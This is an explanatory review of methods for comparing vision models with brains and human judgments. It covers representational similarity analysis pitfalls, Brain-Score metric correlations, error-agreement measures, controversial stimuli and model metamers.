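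Learning order explains part of the imbalance. Training the network on the hard feature first narrowed the gap but didn't close it. The rest seems to come from the number of ways to compute a hard feature. To check whether exactly one of two inputs is on, a network can test for "at least one, but not both", or for "the first without the second, or the second without the first". These methods produce different intermediate activity, so the variation related to a hard feature can spread over several patterns. The gap disappeared when the researchers trained the hard feature first and also counted every pattern formed by its four inputs.

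How common a feature is also affects its share of the variance. Features present in 10% of the training examples accounted for less than equally difficult features present in 50%, although the network learned both perfectly.

The bias can also favor a feature that is harder to learn. On images of single objects that varied in color, texture and shape, plain convolutional networks represented color most strongly, as expected, since color was the easiest to learn. ResNets, whose extra connections let activity skip layers, represented shape most strongly, although they too learned color first. A researcher therefore can't correct for the bias by assuming the easiest feature is always exaggerated.

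### How the imbalance misleads RSA

The variance figures give a rough idea of the effect on RSA. Suppose the easy feature accounts for ten times as much variance as the hard one, and ignore the rest of the activity. Two inputs that differ only in the hard feature are then 1 unit apart. Inputs that differ only in the easy feature are √10 ≈ 3.16 units apart, and inputs that differ in both are √11 ≈ 3.32 units apart.

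Over many inputs, with each feature present half the time, this network has an RSA correlation of about 0.97 with a network that represents only the easy feature and 0.20 with one that represents only the hard feature. RSA therefore makes it look almost identical to the easy-only network, even though it outputs both features perfectly and the easy-only network can't output the hard one at all.

Lampinen and colleagues found the same pattern in trained networks. Networks trained on both features looked very similar to networks trained only on the easy one, and very different from those trained only on the hard one. In the 2024 experiments, two networks that each computed a pair of hard features could look less similar to each other than each did to a network computing only easy ones. Using cosine distance instead of Euclidean distance gave much the same results.

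This complicates using a human ceiling. If the networks trained on hard features stood in for people, the ceiling would be their similarity to one another. A network that had learned only easy features would exceed that ceiling even though it couldn't do the hard tasks. We don't know whether human brains have the same imbalance, and Lampinen and colleagues raise it only as a possibility. But if they do, a model could match most of the variation in brain activity and still lack features that people need for difficult decisions.

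The imbalance can also affect later behavior. Lampinen and colleagues trained new classifiers on the hidden layer of a network that had already learned both the easy and the hard feature. The classifiers' label depended equally on both. When both features were weakly related to the label, the classifiers relied on them equally, but when both predicted it well, the classifiers relied mainly on the easy one. The difference appeared on test items where the two features predicted different labels.

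So the variance a feature takes up is a poor guide to the answers a network already gives, but it can help predict what a new readout will learn. Shape in texture-biased networks raised a similar issue, since researchers could decode it even though the networks' answers mostly followed texture. Here the network does use the weakly represented feature, but a readout trained later may not.

### Computing with encrypted representations

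In the networks above, a linear readout could recover every feature, even those the hidden layer represented weakly. Lampinen and colleagues use homomorphic encryption to show that a system can also compute with information that a linear readout cannot recover.

Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with a secret key can read it. Normally you have to decrypt the data before you can calculate with it, but homomorphic encryption lets a computer calculate with the scrambled data directly. The result is also scrambled, and decrypting it gives the same answer as doing the calculation on the original data.

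A toy scheme, too weak to protect anything, shows how this can work. The secret key is the number 101. The scheme encrypts a 0 or a 1 by adding a small random even number and a random multiple of 101. It decrypts the result by dividing by 101 and checking whether the remainder is odd (1) or even (0). One encryption of 1 is 1 + 6 + 707 = 714, and another is 1 + 2 + 2,020 = 2,023. One encryption of 0 is 0 + 4 + 1,212 = 1,216.

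Suppose a computer without the key must work out whether exactly one of two hidden digits is a 1. It receives 714 and 1,216 and adds them to get 1,930. The key holder decrypts this sum by dividing it by 101, which leaves a remainder of 11. The remainder is odd, so the answer is 1, or yes. This is correct, because the digits were 1 and 0.

The distances between the encrypted numbers don't track which digits they stand for. For example, 714 is closer to 1,216, which stands for a different digit, than to 2,023, which stands for the same one. Representational similarity analysis on these numbers would therefore miss which ones stand for the same digit, the only distinction that matters to the calculation.

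Real homomorphic encryption schemes can handle much more complex calculations, but they are generally too slow for many practical uses. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that similar practical limits may push brains and trained networks towards simpler formats. The example shows that a system can compute a feature that isn't visible in its representational geometry, but it gives us no reason to think that features are hidden this thoroughly in actual vision networks.

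### High RSA scores from correlated features

*Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis* (Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues, 2022) describes the opposite error, in which two systems use different features but score high on RSA. This can happen if the features produce similar distances between the chosen images. Suppose one system registers only shininess and another only shape. If the test images show balloons, light bulbs and dogs, both systems will place the balloons near the light bulbs and far from the dogs.

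To test this, Dujmović and colleagues trained versions of VGG-16 on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories. They trained one version on the ordinary photographs. For the others, they added a single colored pixel to each photograph, in a position that depended on the photograph's category. A network could then classify every image by the pixel's position alone.

They chose the ten pixel positions in three ways. In the positive condition, the distances between pixels were positively correlated with the distances between categories in the normally trained network. If that network represented cats and dogs similarly, for example, the cat pixel and the dog pixel would be close together. In the other two conditions, the correlation was either zero or negative.

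All the networks trained with pixels classified new images perfectly when the pixel was present and fell to about chance when it was missing. The normally trained network did equally well with and without the pixel, so it had learned to use the photograph.

When the test images contained the pixels, the RSA score between the normal network and the network in the positive condition was about as high as the score between two normally trained networks. The score was considerably lower in the other two conditions, which broke the correlation, even though those networks also relied on a single pixel and classified just as accurately. Without the pixels in the test images, the score was low in all three conditions.

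Dujmović and colleagues call the misleading high score a mimic effect, and its dependence on the chosen images a modulation effect. Behavioral agreement on the same images would also be misleading, because the pixel network is always right when the pixel is present and so gives the same answer as the normal network whenever the normal network is right. The difference between the networks would show only on images where the pixel was missing or in the wrong place.

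The researchers repeated the simulation with recordings from macaque IT, an area late in the ventral visual stream. They added small patches to the images the monkeys had seen, placing them so that the distances between patch positions followed the distances between the monkeys' neural responses. A network that relied entirely on the patches matched the recordings as well as one trained on ImageNet and then on the unaltered images. The monkeys never saw the patches, so they and the network were responding to different parts of the picture.

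The earlier simulation is open to the objection that it copied the geometry it was meant to match. A further simulation placed the pixels by category alone, without using any brain data. Pixels for inanimate things went near the top of the image and those for animate things near the bottom, with humans on one side, animals on the other, and faces and bodies in separate groups. The resulting network matched human IT as well as a normally trained network did, while random positions gave a significantly lower score.

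This makes the problem more plausible for ordinary photographs, where cats and dogs are alike in color and texture as well as shape, and neither looks much like an airplane. Dujmović and colleagues call the error probable. But they themselves added the pixels to the images, and they acknowledge that they can't tell from their simulations whether such features drive the scores in existing studies. To find out, researchers would need to identify the feature responsible and show that the score falls when they separate it from the others.

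### A theorem that links representation to function

*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (Almudévar and Ortega, 2026) proves that representational similarity implies functional similarity. Its definitions differ from the ones that RSA and behavioral tests use, which accounts for the apparent conflict with the results above.

Let X be the input and Z₁ and Z₂ two representations of it. The conditional mutual information I(X; Z₂ | Z₁) measures how much Z₂ tells us about X once we already know Z₁. Almudévar and Ortega call the representations similar if neither adds anything to the other:

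I(X; Z₂ | Z₁) = I(X; Z₁ | Z₂) = 0

Functional similarity has the same form, with the correct answer to a task, Y, in place of the input:

I(Y; Z₂ | Z₁) = I(Y; Z₁ | Z₂) = 0

If the input fully determines the correct answer, two representations with the same information about the input must also have the same information about the answer, because any information a representation contains about the answer is also information about the input.

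These definitions count information no matter how complicated a readout would be needed to extract it. Almudévar and Ortega also prove a version for usable information, which counts only what a chosen family of rules can extract, such as all linear rules. This version assumes that rules in the family can convert each representation into the other without loss, that applying one rule after another gives another rule in the family, and that the same input always produces the same activity.

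If an allowed rule ψ converts Z₁ into Z₂, then any readout that works on Z₂ also works on Z₁ after we apply ψ. The same proof works in the other direction, using the rule that converts Z₂ into Z₁.

The two networks with reversed distances are consistent with this theorem. Q converts one hidden layer into the other and Q⁻¹ converts it back, so the networks are representationally similar if we allow all linear rules. They are dissimilar if we allow only rotations and uniform scaling, as RSA in effect does. The theorem doesn't apply in that case, because it doesn't imply that two systems with the same function have similar representations.

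Two representations are functionally similar in this sense when they contain the same information about the correct answer, so that equally good readouts could do equally well. Observers whose representations meet this condition can still give different answers, as the earlier observers who judged by size and by color do. The theorem guarantees only that either observer could learn the other's rule.

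Another difference is that the theorem requires a perfect match. In the simplified version of the network with easy and hard features, the easy feature accounts for 10/11 of the variance in the hidden layer. A network that represents only the easy feature could therefore reconstruct about 91% of that variance while carrying no information about the hard feature.

For the networks that relied on a pixel, a high RSA score doesn't show that either representation could be converted into the other without loss. The theorem also applies to a particular set of inputs. Both hidden layers contain information about the category when the pixel is present. Removing the pixel creates a new set of inputs, and we'd have to check the theorem's conditions again for that set.

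Almudévar and Ortega treat RSA only as an approximation of their own measure, which is how much of each of two representations a fitted rule can reconstruct from the other. Among fully connected networks, RSA scores tracked this measure closely when the rules were limited to rotation and scaling (R² = 0.912).

They also tested the theorem's prediction on 12,459 pairs of layers from 58 trained vision models. For each pair, they fitted a rule that passed one layer's activity to the other network's readout, and they counted the pair as functionally similar if the readout kept more than 95% of its usual accuracy. As representational similarity approached 1, the probability of functional similarity did too. But many pairs with low representational similarity were also functionally similar, as we would expect if networks can solve the same task while keeping different irrelevant details. All the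 models were supervised, and the researchers compared only convolutional networks with each other and fully connected networks with each other.

A comparison between a model and a brain can't meet the theorem's conditions as stated. Neurons respond differently each time the same image appears, and electrodes record only a small sample of them, so no conversion between the model and the recordings will be lossless. How well a model with a high but imperfect score predicts a new decision depends on whether the unmatched activity contains the feature that determines that decision.

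## One set of models ranked by many measures of human-likeness

Most of the cases so far compared models on one or two measures. To find out how often models match human representations but not human decisions, or the reverse, researchers can score many models on many measures and check whether models that rank high on one measure also rank high on the others, usually with rank correlations.

### Correlations among Brain-Score measures

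*How Aligned Are Different Alignment Metrics?* (Ahlert, Klein et al., 2024) made this comparison with data from Brain-Score, the benchmark on which CORnet-S had done so well. For the 80 vision models with scores on all 69 measures considered, the average correlation between measures was 0.198.

The correlations behind that average depended on which kinds of measures were compared. Behavioral measures correlated strongly with one another, especially when they used the same images and human answers. Measures of the same brain area, such as V4 or IT, also tended to correlate. But correlations between neural and behavioral measures were low and sometimes negative.

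Ahlert and colleagues also added two measures from outside Brain-Score: agreement with people's odd-one-out choices, and whether a network relies on the same parts of an image as people do. Only 42 models had scores on every measure. Among these, odd-one-out agreement correlated more strongly with the measures of V1, the first visual area of the cortex, than with other behavioral measures. Reliance on the same image parts did not correlate significantly with any other measure.

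The V1 result is surprising, since odd-one-out choices often depend on what objects are for, but it is also fragile. With 42 models and a correction for the many pairs tested, a correlation had to reach about 0.49 to count as significant, and most didn't. Twenty-five of the models were variants of three designs. Nearly all 42 were ImageNet classifiers, so they differed little in training objective and data, the factors that most affect odd-one-out agreement.

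### How averaging lets behavior dominate

Brain-Score ranks models by the plain average of their neural and behavioral scores, so the score that varies more across models has more influence on the ranking. For example, if neural scores run from 0.45 to 0.50 and behavioral scores from 0.20 to 0.60, having the worst neural score instead of the best lowers a model's average by 0.025, while having the worst behavioral score instead of the best lowers it by 0.20.

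In the Brain-Score data, behavioral scores explained 95.25% of the variance in the overall score, and neural scores explained 33.33%. The percentages add up to more than 100 because the two scores are correlated. If each percentage is a squared correlation with the overall score, the standard deviation of behavioral scores was about 3.7 times that of neural scores, and the correlation between the two was about 0.39. The top two models on Brain-Score ranked only 71st and 75th on neural scores.

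Ahlert and colleagues tried two other ways of combining the measures. Rescaling them all to the same spread before averaging produced an order similar to the original (rank correlation 0.92). Behavior still dominated the ranking, because a few extreme neural scores left the other neural scores close together. Averaging each model's ranks instead of its scores changed the order much more (rank correlation 0.47), so which of two models counts as more brain-like can depend on how the measures are combined.

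A single average also hides how a model got its score. Ahlert and colleagues ask whether a high IT score should count for less if the model matches V1 and V2 poorly, since it may have reached the right result in the wrong way. *Only Brains Align with Brains* (Höfling, Tangemann and colleagues, 2026) therefore examines the pattern of alignment across brain regions.

### Forty-five models on four grouping tasks

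*More Accurate, Less Human* compares 45 models, including much newer ones. Fifteen are vision encoders, which turn an image into a representation, and 30 are vision-language models, which take an image and a question and answer in text. Seven of the vision-language models are open, so anyone can download them, and the other 23 are closed models from the GPT, Claude and Gemini families. All 45 did four tasks that involve grouping things or seeing a shape as a whole.

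| Task | Items | Human comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Name the object in a silhouette | 80 | Ten people's answers to every image |
| Pick the odd one out of three chart colors | 120 | Choices implied by 20 people's similarity judgments |
| Count the colors in a scatterplot | 40 | No human answers to individual plots |
| Pick the odd one out of three objects | 500 | Most common human choice in THINGS |

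Only the silhouettes have both a correct answer and individual human answers, so the researchers calculated kappa for that task alone. On average, people named 71.9% of the silhouettes correctly, and the average kappa between two people was 0.489. The table shows some of the models, with a 95% confidence interval for accuracy.

| Observer | Accuracy | Kappa with people |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP (encoder) | 75.0% (66–84) | 0.453 |
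| SigLIP (encoder) | 83.8% (75–91) | 0.365 |
| LLaVA-1.5 (open) | 70.0% (60–80) | 0.452 |
| Idefics2 (open) | 82.5% (75–90) | 0.347 |
| GPT-5.4 (closed) | 77.5% (69–86) | 0.536 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro (closed) | 85.1% (77–92) | 0.493 |
| GPT-5.5 (closed) | 76.2% (66–85) | 0.510 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (closed) | 77.5% (69–85) | 0.589 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (closed) | 81.2% (72–89) | 0.329 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (closed) | 83.8% (76–91) | 0.372 |

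Thirty-four of the 45 models were more accurate than the average person. Only four of these also reached the human level of kappa: GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4 Pro, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. The median kappa of the other 30 was 78% of the human level. Across all 45 models, the rankings by accuracy and by kappa correlated at 0.38. The two rankings put 37% of pairs of models in opposite orders.

Differences in accuracy limit kappa, but here the limit is too high to explain the low values. SigLIP could have reached about 0.66 with a person of average accuracy. When the researchers compared each person with the other nine, kappa ranged from 0.313 to 0.616. Claude Opus 4.6 was therefore about as close to the group as the most typical people in it, so the highest scores don't show that a model was more consistent with people than people are with each other.

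The order of the models also changed from task to task, with rank correlations between 0.15 and 0.62. DINOv2 was the best encoder on color triplets (70%) but average on object triplets, where CLIP was best. BEiT, an encoder trained to fill in hidden parts of images, had the highest counting score (92.5%) but matched people's most common answer to silhouettes less often than any other model (33.8%).

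The counting score, however, is plain accuracy, because there were no human answers to match. Earlier research suggests that people can keep apart only about 6 to 12 color categories, but the researchers looked for a similar limit in the models and didn't find one. A low correlation between counting and another task therefore doesn't show that two measures of human-likeness disagree.

### Open models whose answers express little grouping

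The seven open vision-language models did poorly at picking the odd one out. On object triplets, none beat the 39% that a model would get by always choosing the same position. On colors, only three beat the 35% that this strategy would get, and the best reached 45%. The researchers conclude that little of the organization in these models' vision encoders reaches their written answers. LLaVA-1.5, for example, receives images through a CLIP encoder but matched people on only 32.2% of object triplets, while the CLIP encoder in the study matched them on 49.8%.

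This resembles the earlier cases in which a representation contained information that the readout didn't use, but the evidence is indirect. The encoders processed the three images separately, and the researchers picked the odd one out from the distances between the representations. A vision-language model received a single picture of three numbered items and had to write the number of the odd one. It might group the objects as people do and still fail to connect the odd one to its number.

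The researchers reply that GPT-5 Nano, the smallest closed model they tested, answered in text and still beat the best encoder on both kinds of triplet. So having to answer in text isn't an obstacle for every model, though it could still be one for small open models.

LLaVA-1.5's result on silhouettes also narrows the claim. Its kappa was 0.452, almost the same as CLIP's 0.453, so its written answers can reflect shape in a way that produces human-like errors. Researchers could test directly whether the grouping is lost between the encoder and the written answer by comparing distances in each vision-language model's encoder with the model's answers to the same triplets.

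### Small sets of public images

Eighty silhouettes are too few to separate most of the models. Of the 34 that scored above the human average in accuracy, only 13 have a confidence interval entirely above it. Of the four that matched people on kappa, only GPT-5.4 Pro does.

Kappa is even less certain. Klein and colleagues simulated intervals about 0.2 wide with 400 trials, which suggests a width of roughly 0.45 with 80. Comparing a model with ten people instead of one should narrow this somewhat. Even so, the difference of 0.26 between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 might largely reflect which images the researchers used. The highest of 45 uncertain scores also tend to be overestimates, so some of the four leaders would probably score lower on new silhouettes.

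The counting task is even smaller, with 40 plots and a margin of error of up to 15.5 percentage points. The 500 object triplets give a more precise estimate, with a margin of at most 4.4 points.

The study used existing silhouettes, object photographs and human answers that were already public, so closed models may have seen some of them in training. A model that had learned the correct labels would get more of the difficult silhouettes right, including ones that people usually miss, which would raise its accuracy and lower its kappa. This could create part of the gap that the study reports. Exposure to the human answers could instead raise kappa.

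### Noise, restricted range and accuracy

A low correlation between two measures can also arise when the underlying properties are closely related. One reason is noise. If we repeated a measurement with new images, the correlation between the two sets of scores would be its reliability. The expected correlation between two noisy measures is:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of one × reliability of the other)

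If both reliabilities are 0.5, a true correlation of 0.4 appears as 0.2, so noise could explain much of the low average correlation on Brain-Score. But noise could reduce a perfect correlation to an average of 0.198 only if the reliabilities were about 0.2. At least one of the measures is much more reliable than that. When Klein and colleagues resampled the trials in the 2021 data, the ranking of networks by average kappa changed little.

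Restricted range is another reason. If all the models in a comparison score similarly on one measure, there is little variation for another measure to correlate with. In the silhouette results, for example, the Pearson correlation between accuracy and kappa, calculated from the study's table, is about 0.59 across all 45 models. It drops to about 0.42 without the three models that recognized fewer than half of the silhouettes, and it is about −0.06 among the 23 closed models.

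Gokce and Schrimpf (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream*, show how the same thing can happen with neural scores. They trained over 600 networks that varied in design, size and amount of training data. To score behavior, they measured how well each network's pattern of confusions between objects correlated with that of primates. To score the match to the brain, they used linear fits to predict neural recordings in V1, V2, V4 and IT from each network.

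The behavioral score kept rising with more computation and closely followed classification accuracy, but the neural score leveled off. With C as the number of training operations divided by 10¹³, the fitted curves are:

behavioral score = 1 − 1.4 × C^(−0.06)

neural score = 0.48 − 0.55 × C^(−0.16)

Increasing compute from 10¹⁸ to 10²⁰ operations raises the behavioral score from about 0.30 to 0.47, but the neural score only from about 0.39 to 0.44. Both scores rise with accuracy, and therefore correlate, in a collection that includes poorly trained networks, but the neural score barely changes among well-trained ones. In *Performance-optimized deep neural networks are evolving into worse models of inferotemporal visual cortex*, Linsley, Rodriguez and colleagues (2023) even found that more accurate ImageNet classifiers tended to match IT less well.

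The separation is still real when the range of models is restricted. A researcher choosing among good models has only that range to work with, and within it a better neural score may be little help in predicting behavior. Gokce and Schrimpf also found that some convolutional networks had fairly high neural scores before any training, when they could not yet recognize objects. However, their curve for behavior approaches a perfect score only when extrapolated far beyond the networks they trained.

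Differences in accuracy can raise or lower the correlation between two measures. Two measures that both rise with accuracy will correlate even if nothing else connects them, which may be one reason behavioral measures correlate with one another. Kappa on silhouettes should be highest in models about as accurate as people, because above that level a model's additional correct answers are mostly on images that people get wrong. The open vision-language models fit this pattern. Every one that was more accurate than people had a lower kappa than LLaVA-1.5, which was slightly less accurate than people. When one measure rises and then falls as another increases, their correlation can be near zero even if they are strongly related.

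### Measures that also compare the wrong answers

Other studies report a closer connection between behavior and representation. Xu, Bikakis and colleagues (2025) suspected that kappa loses useful information by ignoring which wrong answer each observer gave. In *Measuring Error Alignment for Decision-Making Systems*, they proposed two measures that use this information.

Misclassification agreement uses only the images that both observers get wrong. It measures how often they give the same wrong answer, corrected for chance in the same way as kappa. Suppose two observers both miss 20 images and give the same wrong answer to 12 of them. If each spreads its wrong answers evenly over the same four categories, they would coincide a quarter of the time by chance, so:

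misclassification agreement = (0.60 − 0.25) / (1 − 0.25) ≈ 0.47

Class-level error similarity compares how two observers' mistakes are distributed. For each true category, researchers calculate how each observer's errors divide among the wrong answers. For example, an observer might label 70% of the misclassified bears as dogs and 30% as cats. The Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions, measures how much the two observers differ. If D is the average divergence, weighted by the number of errors in each category, the score is 1 / (1 + D). The calculation doesn't require answers to individual images, so researchers can apply it to older studies that published only confusion tables.

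Xu and colleagues applied these measures and kappa to 14 of the 17 datasets of altered images from 2021, to ImageNet-A, and to two collections of kitchen videos. Many pairs of observers had a high kappa but low misclassification agreement, mostly on heavily altered images that both found difficult. After correction for chance, two people gave the same wrong answers less often than most pairs of networks did on photographs repainted in other styles. Overall, a person and a network were less alike than two people or two networks were.

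Xu and colleagues also compared pairs of networks on their internal activity and output probabilities. Within a single dataset, the behavioral and representational measures had strong or very strong rank correlations on average. Pooling the datasets lowered the correlations.

This is compatible with the low correlations on Brain-Score because the comparisons differ. Ahlert and colleagues asked whether networks with more primate-like representations also behave more like primates, while Xu and colleagues asked whether two networks with similar representations also make similar errors. Two convolutional networks trained on the same photographs tend to be alike in both respects, while a convolutional network and a large transformer may differ in both. Similarities between related networks can produce a strong correlation, but they don't help us pick the network most like a person. Xu and colleagues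 had no human brain data and say their result may not extend to people.

*Evaluating Representational Similarity Measures from the Lens of Functional Correspondence* (2024) reports that measures of overall geometry track behavioral measures well, while linear prediction does so only moderately. Centered kernel alignment (CKA), one of the geometric measures, compares similarities between items, as RSA does. Many of Brain-Score's neural scores come from linear prediction, so the method may explain part of their weak link with behavior.

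Some measures of human-likeness may correlate across models because they share a cause. *Characterizing Universal Object Representations Across Vision Models* reports that, among 162 models, those whose dimensions recur more widely in other models predict macaque IT better (r = 0.74). The paper argues that such dimensions reflect the structure of the visual world, and it also links them to human judgments. If so, learning these dimensions could make a model match both macaque IT and human judgments better, without either match causing the other.

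### Training a network toward monkey recordings

Testing whether a more brain-like representation changes behavior requires changing the representation. Dapello, Kar and colleagues (2023) did this in *Aligning Model and Macaque Inferior Temporal Cortex Representations Improves Model-to-Human Behavioral Alignment*, using recordings from the IT cortex of six macaques. They retrained CORnet-S to make its late representations more like the recordings while preserving its ability to recognize objects. By varying the training, they produced networks that differed in their similarity to IT, and they checked this similarity on animals left out of the training.

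Networks that matched IT more closely also agreed better with human behavior, and the correlation was strong. The improvement held across two sets of images with different statistics, but it did not extend to object categories missing from the IT training data.

This is better evidence for coupling than a correlation among ready-made models. All the networks started as CORnet-S, so differences in design or original training can't explain the result. The retraining could still have helped in other ways, for example by giving the networks more exposure to the objects in the test. To attribute the gain to the recordings, we'd want to see a smaller gain from the same amount of training toward scrambled recordings.

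Such a causal effect is compatible with low correlations on Brain-Score. Making a network more like IT may improve its behavior even if the differences among existing networks come mostly from something else, such as the amount of training data.

Other experiments with neural data measured robustness instead. *Monkey upload* describes earlier work in which researchers trained a ResNet-18 both to classify small photographs and to match representational dissimilarities from the visual cortex of mice. The network became more resistant to noise and adversarial images, but we can't tell from this whether it makes the same errors as people.

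Adversarial training changes a network's behavior, making it resist adversarial images, without using any brain data. In the monkey comparison by Qian and colleagues, adversarial training brought networks no closer to macaque V4 and IT, although it made them much less similar to ordinary networks. Gokce and Schrimpf found better alignment after adversarial training, but the gains followed the curves they had already fitted to ordinary networks.

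A different test did find a large effect of robustness. *Feature accentuation along the encoding axes of IT neurons uncovers hidden differences* compares an ordinary ResNet-50 with an adversarially robust version. Both predicted IT responses to natural images almost equally well. The researchers then used each network to create images meant to raise a neuron's activity by specific amounts, and showed them to the same monkey the next day. The robust network's images controlled the neurons precisely, and did so far better than the ordinary network's images.

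## Images synthesized to separate models from people

Besides images that control neurons, researchers have synthesized images for recognition tasks, where they can compare a network's decisions with people's.

### Why ordinary images separate models poorly

If two networks are nearly always right on a set of images, they must nearly always agree. In *Controversial Stimuli*, Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2020) tested two very different networks on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. One misclassified 0.47% of the test digits and the other 1.00%, so they gave the same answer on at least 98.5% of them. In a random sample of 100 digits, we'd expect the networks to disagree on one or two at most.

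The more accurate of two networks may rely on a shortcut. Golan and colleagues imagine a network that distinguishes pets from wild animals by traces the camera leaves in the image, since owners tend to photograph pets with phones, while professionals photograph wild animals with better cameras. Another network might rely on the animal's appearance, as people do, and be less accurate on these photographs.

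### How to make two models disagree

A controversial stimulus is an image that two models confidently classify in different ways. Suppose we want model A to detect a 7 and no 3, and model B to detect a 3 and no 7. If P_A(7) is the probability that model A gives to the image containing a 7, the score to maximize is:

controversiality = the smallest of P_A(7), 1 − P_A(3), P_B(3) and 1 − P_B(7)

Each digit has its own probability, and these don't have to add up to 1, so a model can detect several digits or none. If A gives 0.9 to "7" and 0.1 to "3", while B gives 0.8 to "3" and 0.3 to "7", the four values are 0.9, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, and the score is the lowest of these, 0.7. The score rises only if the image changes so that B gives a lower probability to "7".

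A program starts with random noise and repeatedly adjusts the pixels to raise the score. Golan and colleagues required a score of at least 0.75, which the program sometimes failed to reach.

Whatever people see in such an image, at least one model fails to match them. If they see a 7 but not a 3, model B is wrong, and if they see a 3 but not a 7, model A is wrong. If they see both digits or neither, both models are wrong. So the researchers don't need to decide in advance what the image shows. With adversarial images, they usually must assume that a small change to a photograph leaves its true category unchanged.

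### Which models predicted people's judgments

Golan and colleagues compared nine models on MNIST and seven on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories. For MNIST, 30 people rated 720 controversial images and 100 ordinary test digits. For CIFAR-10, two groups of 30 each rated 420 controversial images and 60 ordinary photographs. For every image, people rated how likely each of the ten categories was to be present. A model's score is the correlation between its probabilities and a person's ratings, averaged over people.

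Most of the models were trained only on the discriminative task of labeling images. The Analysis-by-Synthesis model has a separate generative network for each digit and favors the digit whose network best accounts for the image. JEM-20 has the same design as Wide-ResNet, an ordinary classifier, but was also trained on the generative task of modeling the images themselves. Before answering, it adjusts the input image in 20 steps to make the image more probable under the model.

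| Image set | Model | Controversial images | Ordinary images |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Analysis by Synthesis | 0.671 | 0.779 |
| MNIST | Pixel-by-pixel comparison with training digits | 0.621 | 0.675 |
| MNIST | Adversarially trained network | 0.565 | 0.887 |
| MNIST | Small VGG | 0.434 | 0.919 |
| CIFAR-10 | JEM-20 | 0.351 | 0.827 |
| CIFAR-10 | Adversarially trained ResNet-50 | 0.340 | 0.696 |
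| CIFAR-10 | VGG-16, first trained on ImageNet | 0.166 | 0.894 |
| CIFAR-10 | Wide-ResNet | 0.162 | 0.795 |

When the program synthesized images to make two ordinary digit classifiers disagree, the images usually looked meaningless to people, which counted against both classifiers. One classifier had also trained on letters, scrambled digits and other non-digits, yet it still detected digits in these images. When the program synthesized images to make an ordinary classifier disagree with the Analysis-by-Synthesis model, people almost always saw the digit that Analysis-by-Synthesis detected.

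The models ranked very differently on ordinary images. The rank correlation between the two sets of scores, calculated from the study's full results, is −0.77 for the nine MNIST models and 0.29 for the seven CIFAR-10 models. The study's overall ranking pools all the images, so it mostly reflects the controversial ones, which outnumber the ordinary ones by about seven to one. No model reached the human ceiling in either experiment.

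The reversal on MNIST is less dramatic than it looks, because the Analysis-by-Synthesis model labels 99% of test digits correctly. Its lower score on ordinary digits must come mostly from how it spreads its probabilities over the ten digits, not its first choices. Accuracy differs more on CIFAR-10, where the adversarially trained ResNet-50 in the table misclassified 13% of the test photographs and VGG-16 misclassified 4%.

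Golan and colleagues suggest that human recognition may include some generative inference. JEM-20's advantage over Wide-ResNet supports this, because the two share a design but only JEM-20 has the 20-step adjustment. However, on controversial images, JEM-20 was not significantly better than the adversarially trained networks, which had no generative training. Resistance to small changes in the image could therefore explain part of its advantage.

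The CIFAR-10 ratings also depend on the instructions. In pilot tests, some people rated every category at zero for any image that didn't look natural. The researchers then told participants that every image contained hints of at least one category and offered a bonus for detecting objects that were hard to recognize. People may therefore have reported objects they would otherwise have ignored.

### Model metamers

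Researchers use controversial stimuli to compare final answers. In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) instead tested individual layers. A model metamer is a synthetic input that produces nearly the same activity in a chosen layer as a natural input does.

To make one, a program records the layer's activity a for a photograph and its activity a′ for an image of random noise. It then adjusts the noise image's pixels, leaving the network unchanged, to reduce the relative difference between the two:

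relative difference = ‖a′ − a‖ / ‖a‖

The double bars mean the length of a vector, so the numerator is the Euclidean distance. Later layers in a feedforward network receive only what earlier layers pass on, so if the two images produce the same activity in one layer, they also produce the same activity in every later layer, and the network gives them the same label.

Suppose an image has only two pixels, and a layer has a single unit that adds them. The photograph (3, 1) gives an activity of 4. A noise image (0.5, 1.5) gives 2, and the program raises both pixels equally until the image becomes (1.5, 2.5), which also gives 4. The left pixel is brighter in the photograph and the right in the metamer, but no later layer can distinguish the two images. Someone who classifies images by which side is brighter would put them in different categories.

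*Model Metamers Reveal Invariances in Graph Neural Networks* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) gives a general rule for small changes to a network's input. If the input has d values and a layer responds to r independent directions of change, the input can vary in d − r directions without affecting the layer. The paper studies networks that process graphs, but the same calculation applies to images. A version of AlexNet that takes 227 × 227 color images has 154,587 input values and 4,096 units in its penultimate layer, so at least 150,491 directions of change have no effect on that layer.

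Recognizing a dog requires ignoring its position and the lighting, so discarding information isn't necessarily a fault. The metamer test checks whether people ignore the same information as the network. If they do, they should put the metamer in the same category as the photograph, even if they can see that the two images differ. If they can't categorize it that way, the network is treating images as equivalent that people categorize differently.

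A network that fails this test cannot be a full account of human recognition, but passing is only weak evidence that it is one. A network that copied its input from layer to layer would pass, because it would discard nothing and all its metamers would look like the original photographs.

### Recognition at early and late layers

Feather and colleagues made metamers from several layers of ten vision networks, five trained on ImageNet and five on larger datasets. People sorted the images into 16 categories. They recognized metamers from early layers, which closely resembled the original photographs. Recognition fell for metamers from later layers. For the last layers, it was close to the 6.25% expected from guessing, and many of the images looked like noise. People's wrong answers to these images had no reliable pattern.

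The ImageNet group included the networks that ranked first, second and fourth on a benchmark of neural prediction at the time of the experiment. Networks trained without labels gave similar results, as did two networks trained to recognize spoken words. Training on stylized images makes networks favor shape on cue-conflict images, but the late-layer metamers of networks trained this way were just as hard to recognize as those of standard networks. A network can therefore rely more on shape than texture and still discard details that people need to recognize an object.

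The experiment shows only that the layer gives the same response to a photograph and to some images that people can't recognize. It doesn't measure how often a network confuses images that people would encounter. The program started with noise, and a layer's metamers for a photograph include many images that the program didn't produce, some of them much more like the photograph.

### What adversarial training changed

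Feather and colleagues found that adversarial training made metamers easier for people to recognize in all five vision networks they first tested. Training on images with random changes of the same size as the adversarial ones did not have this effect. Late-layer metamers were still harder to recognize than natural images.

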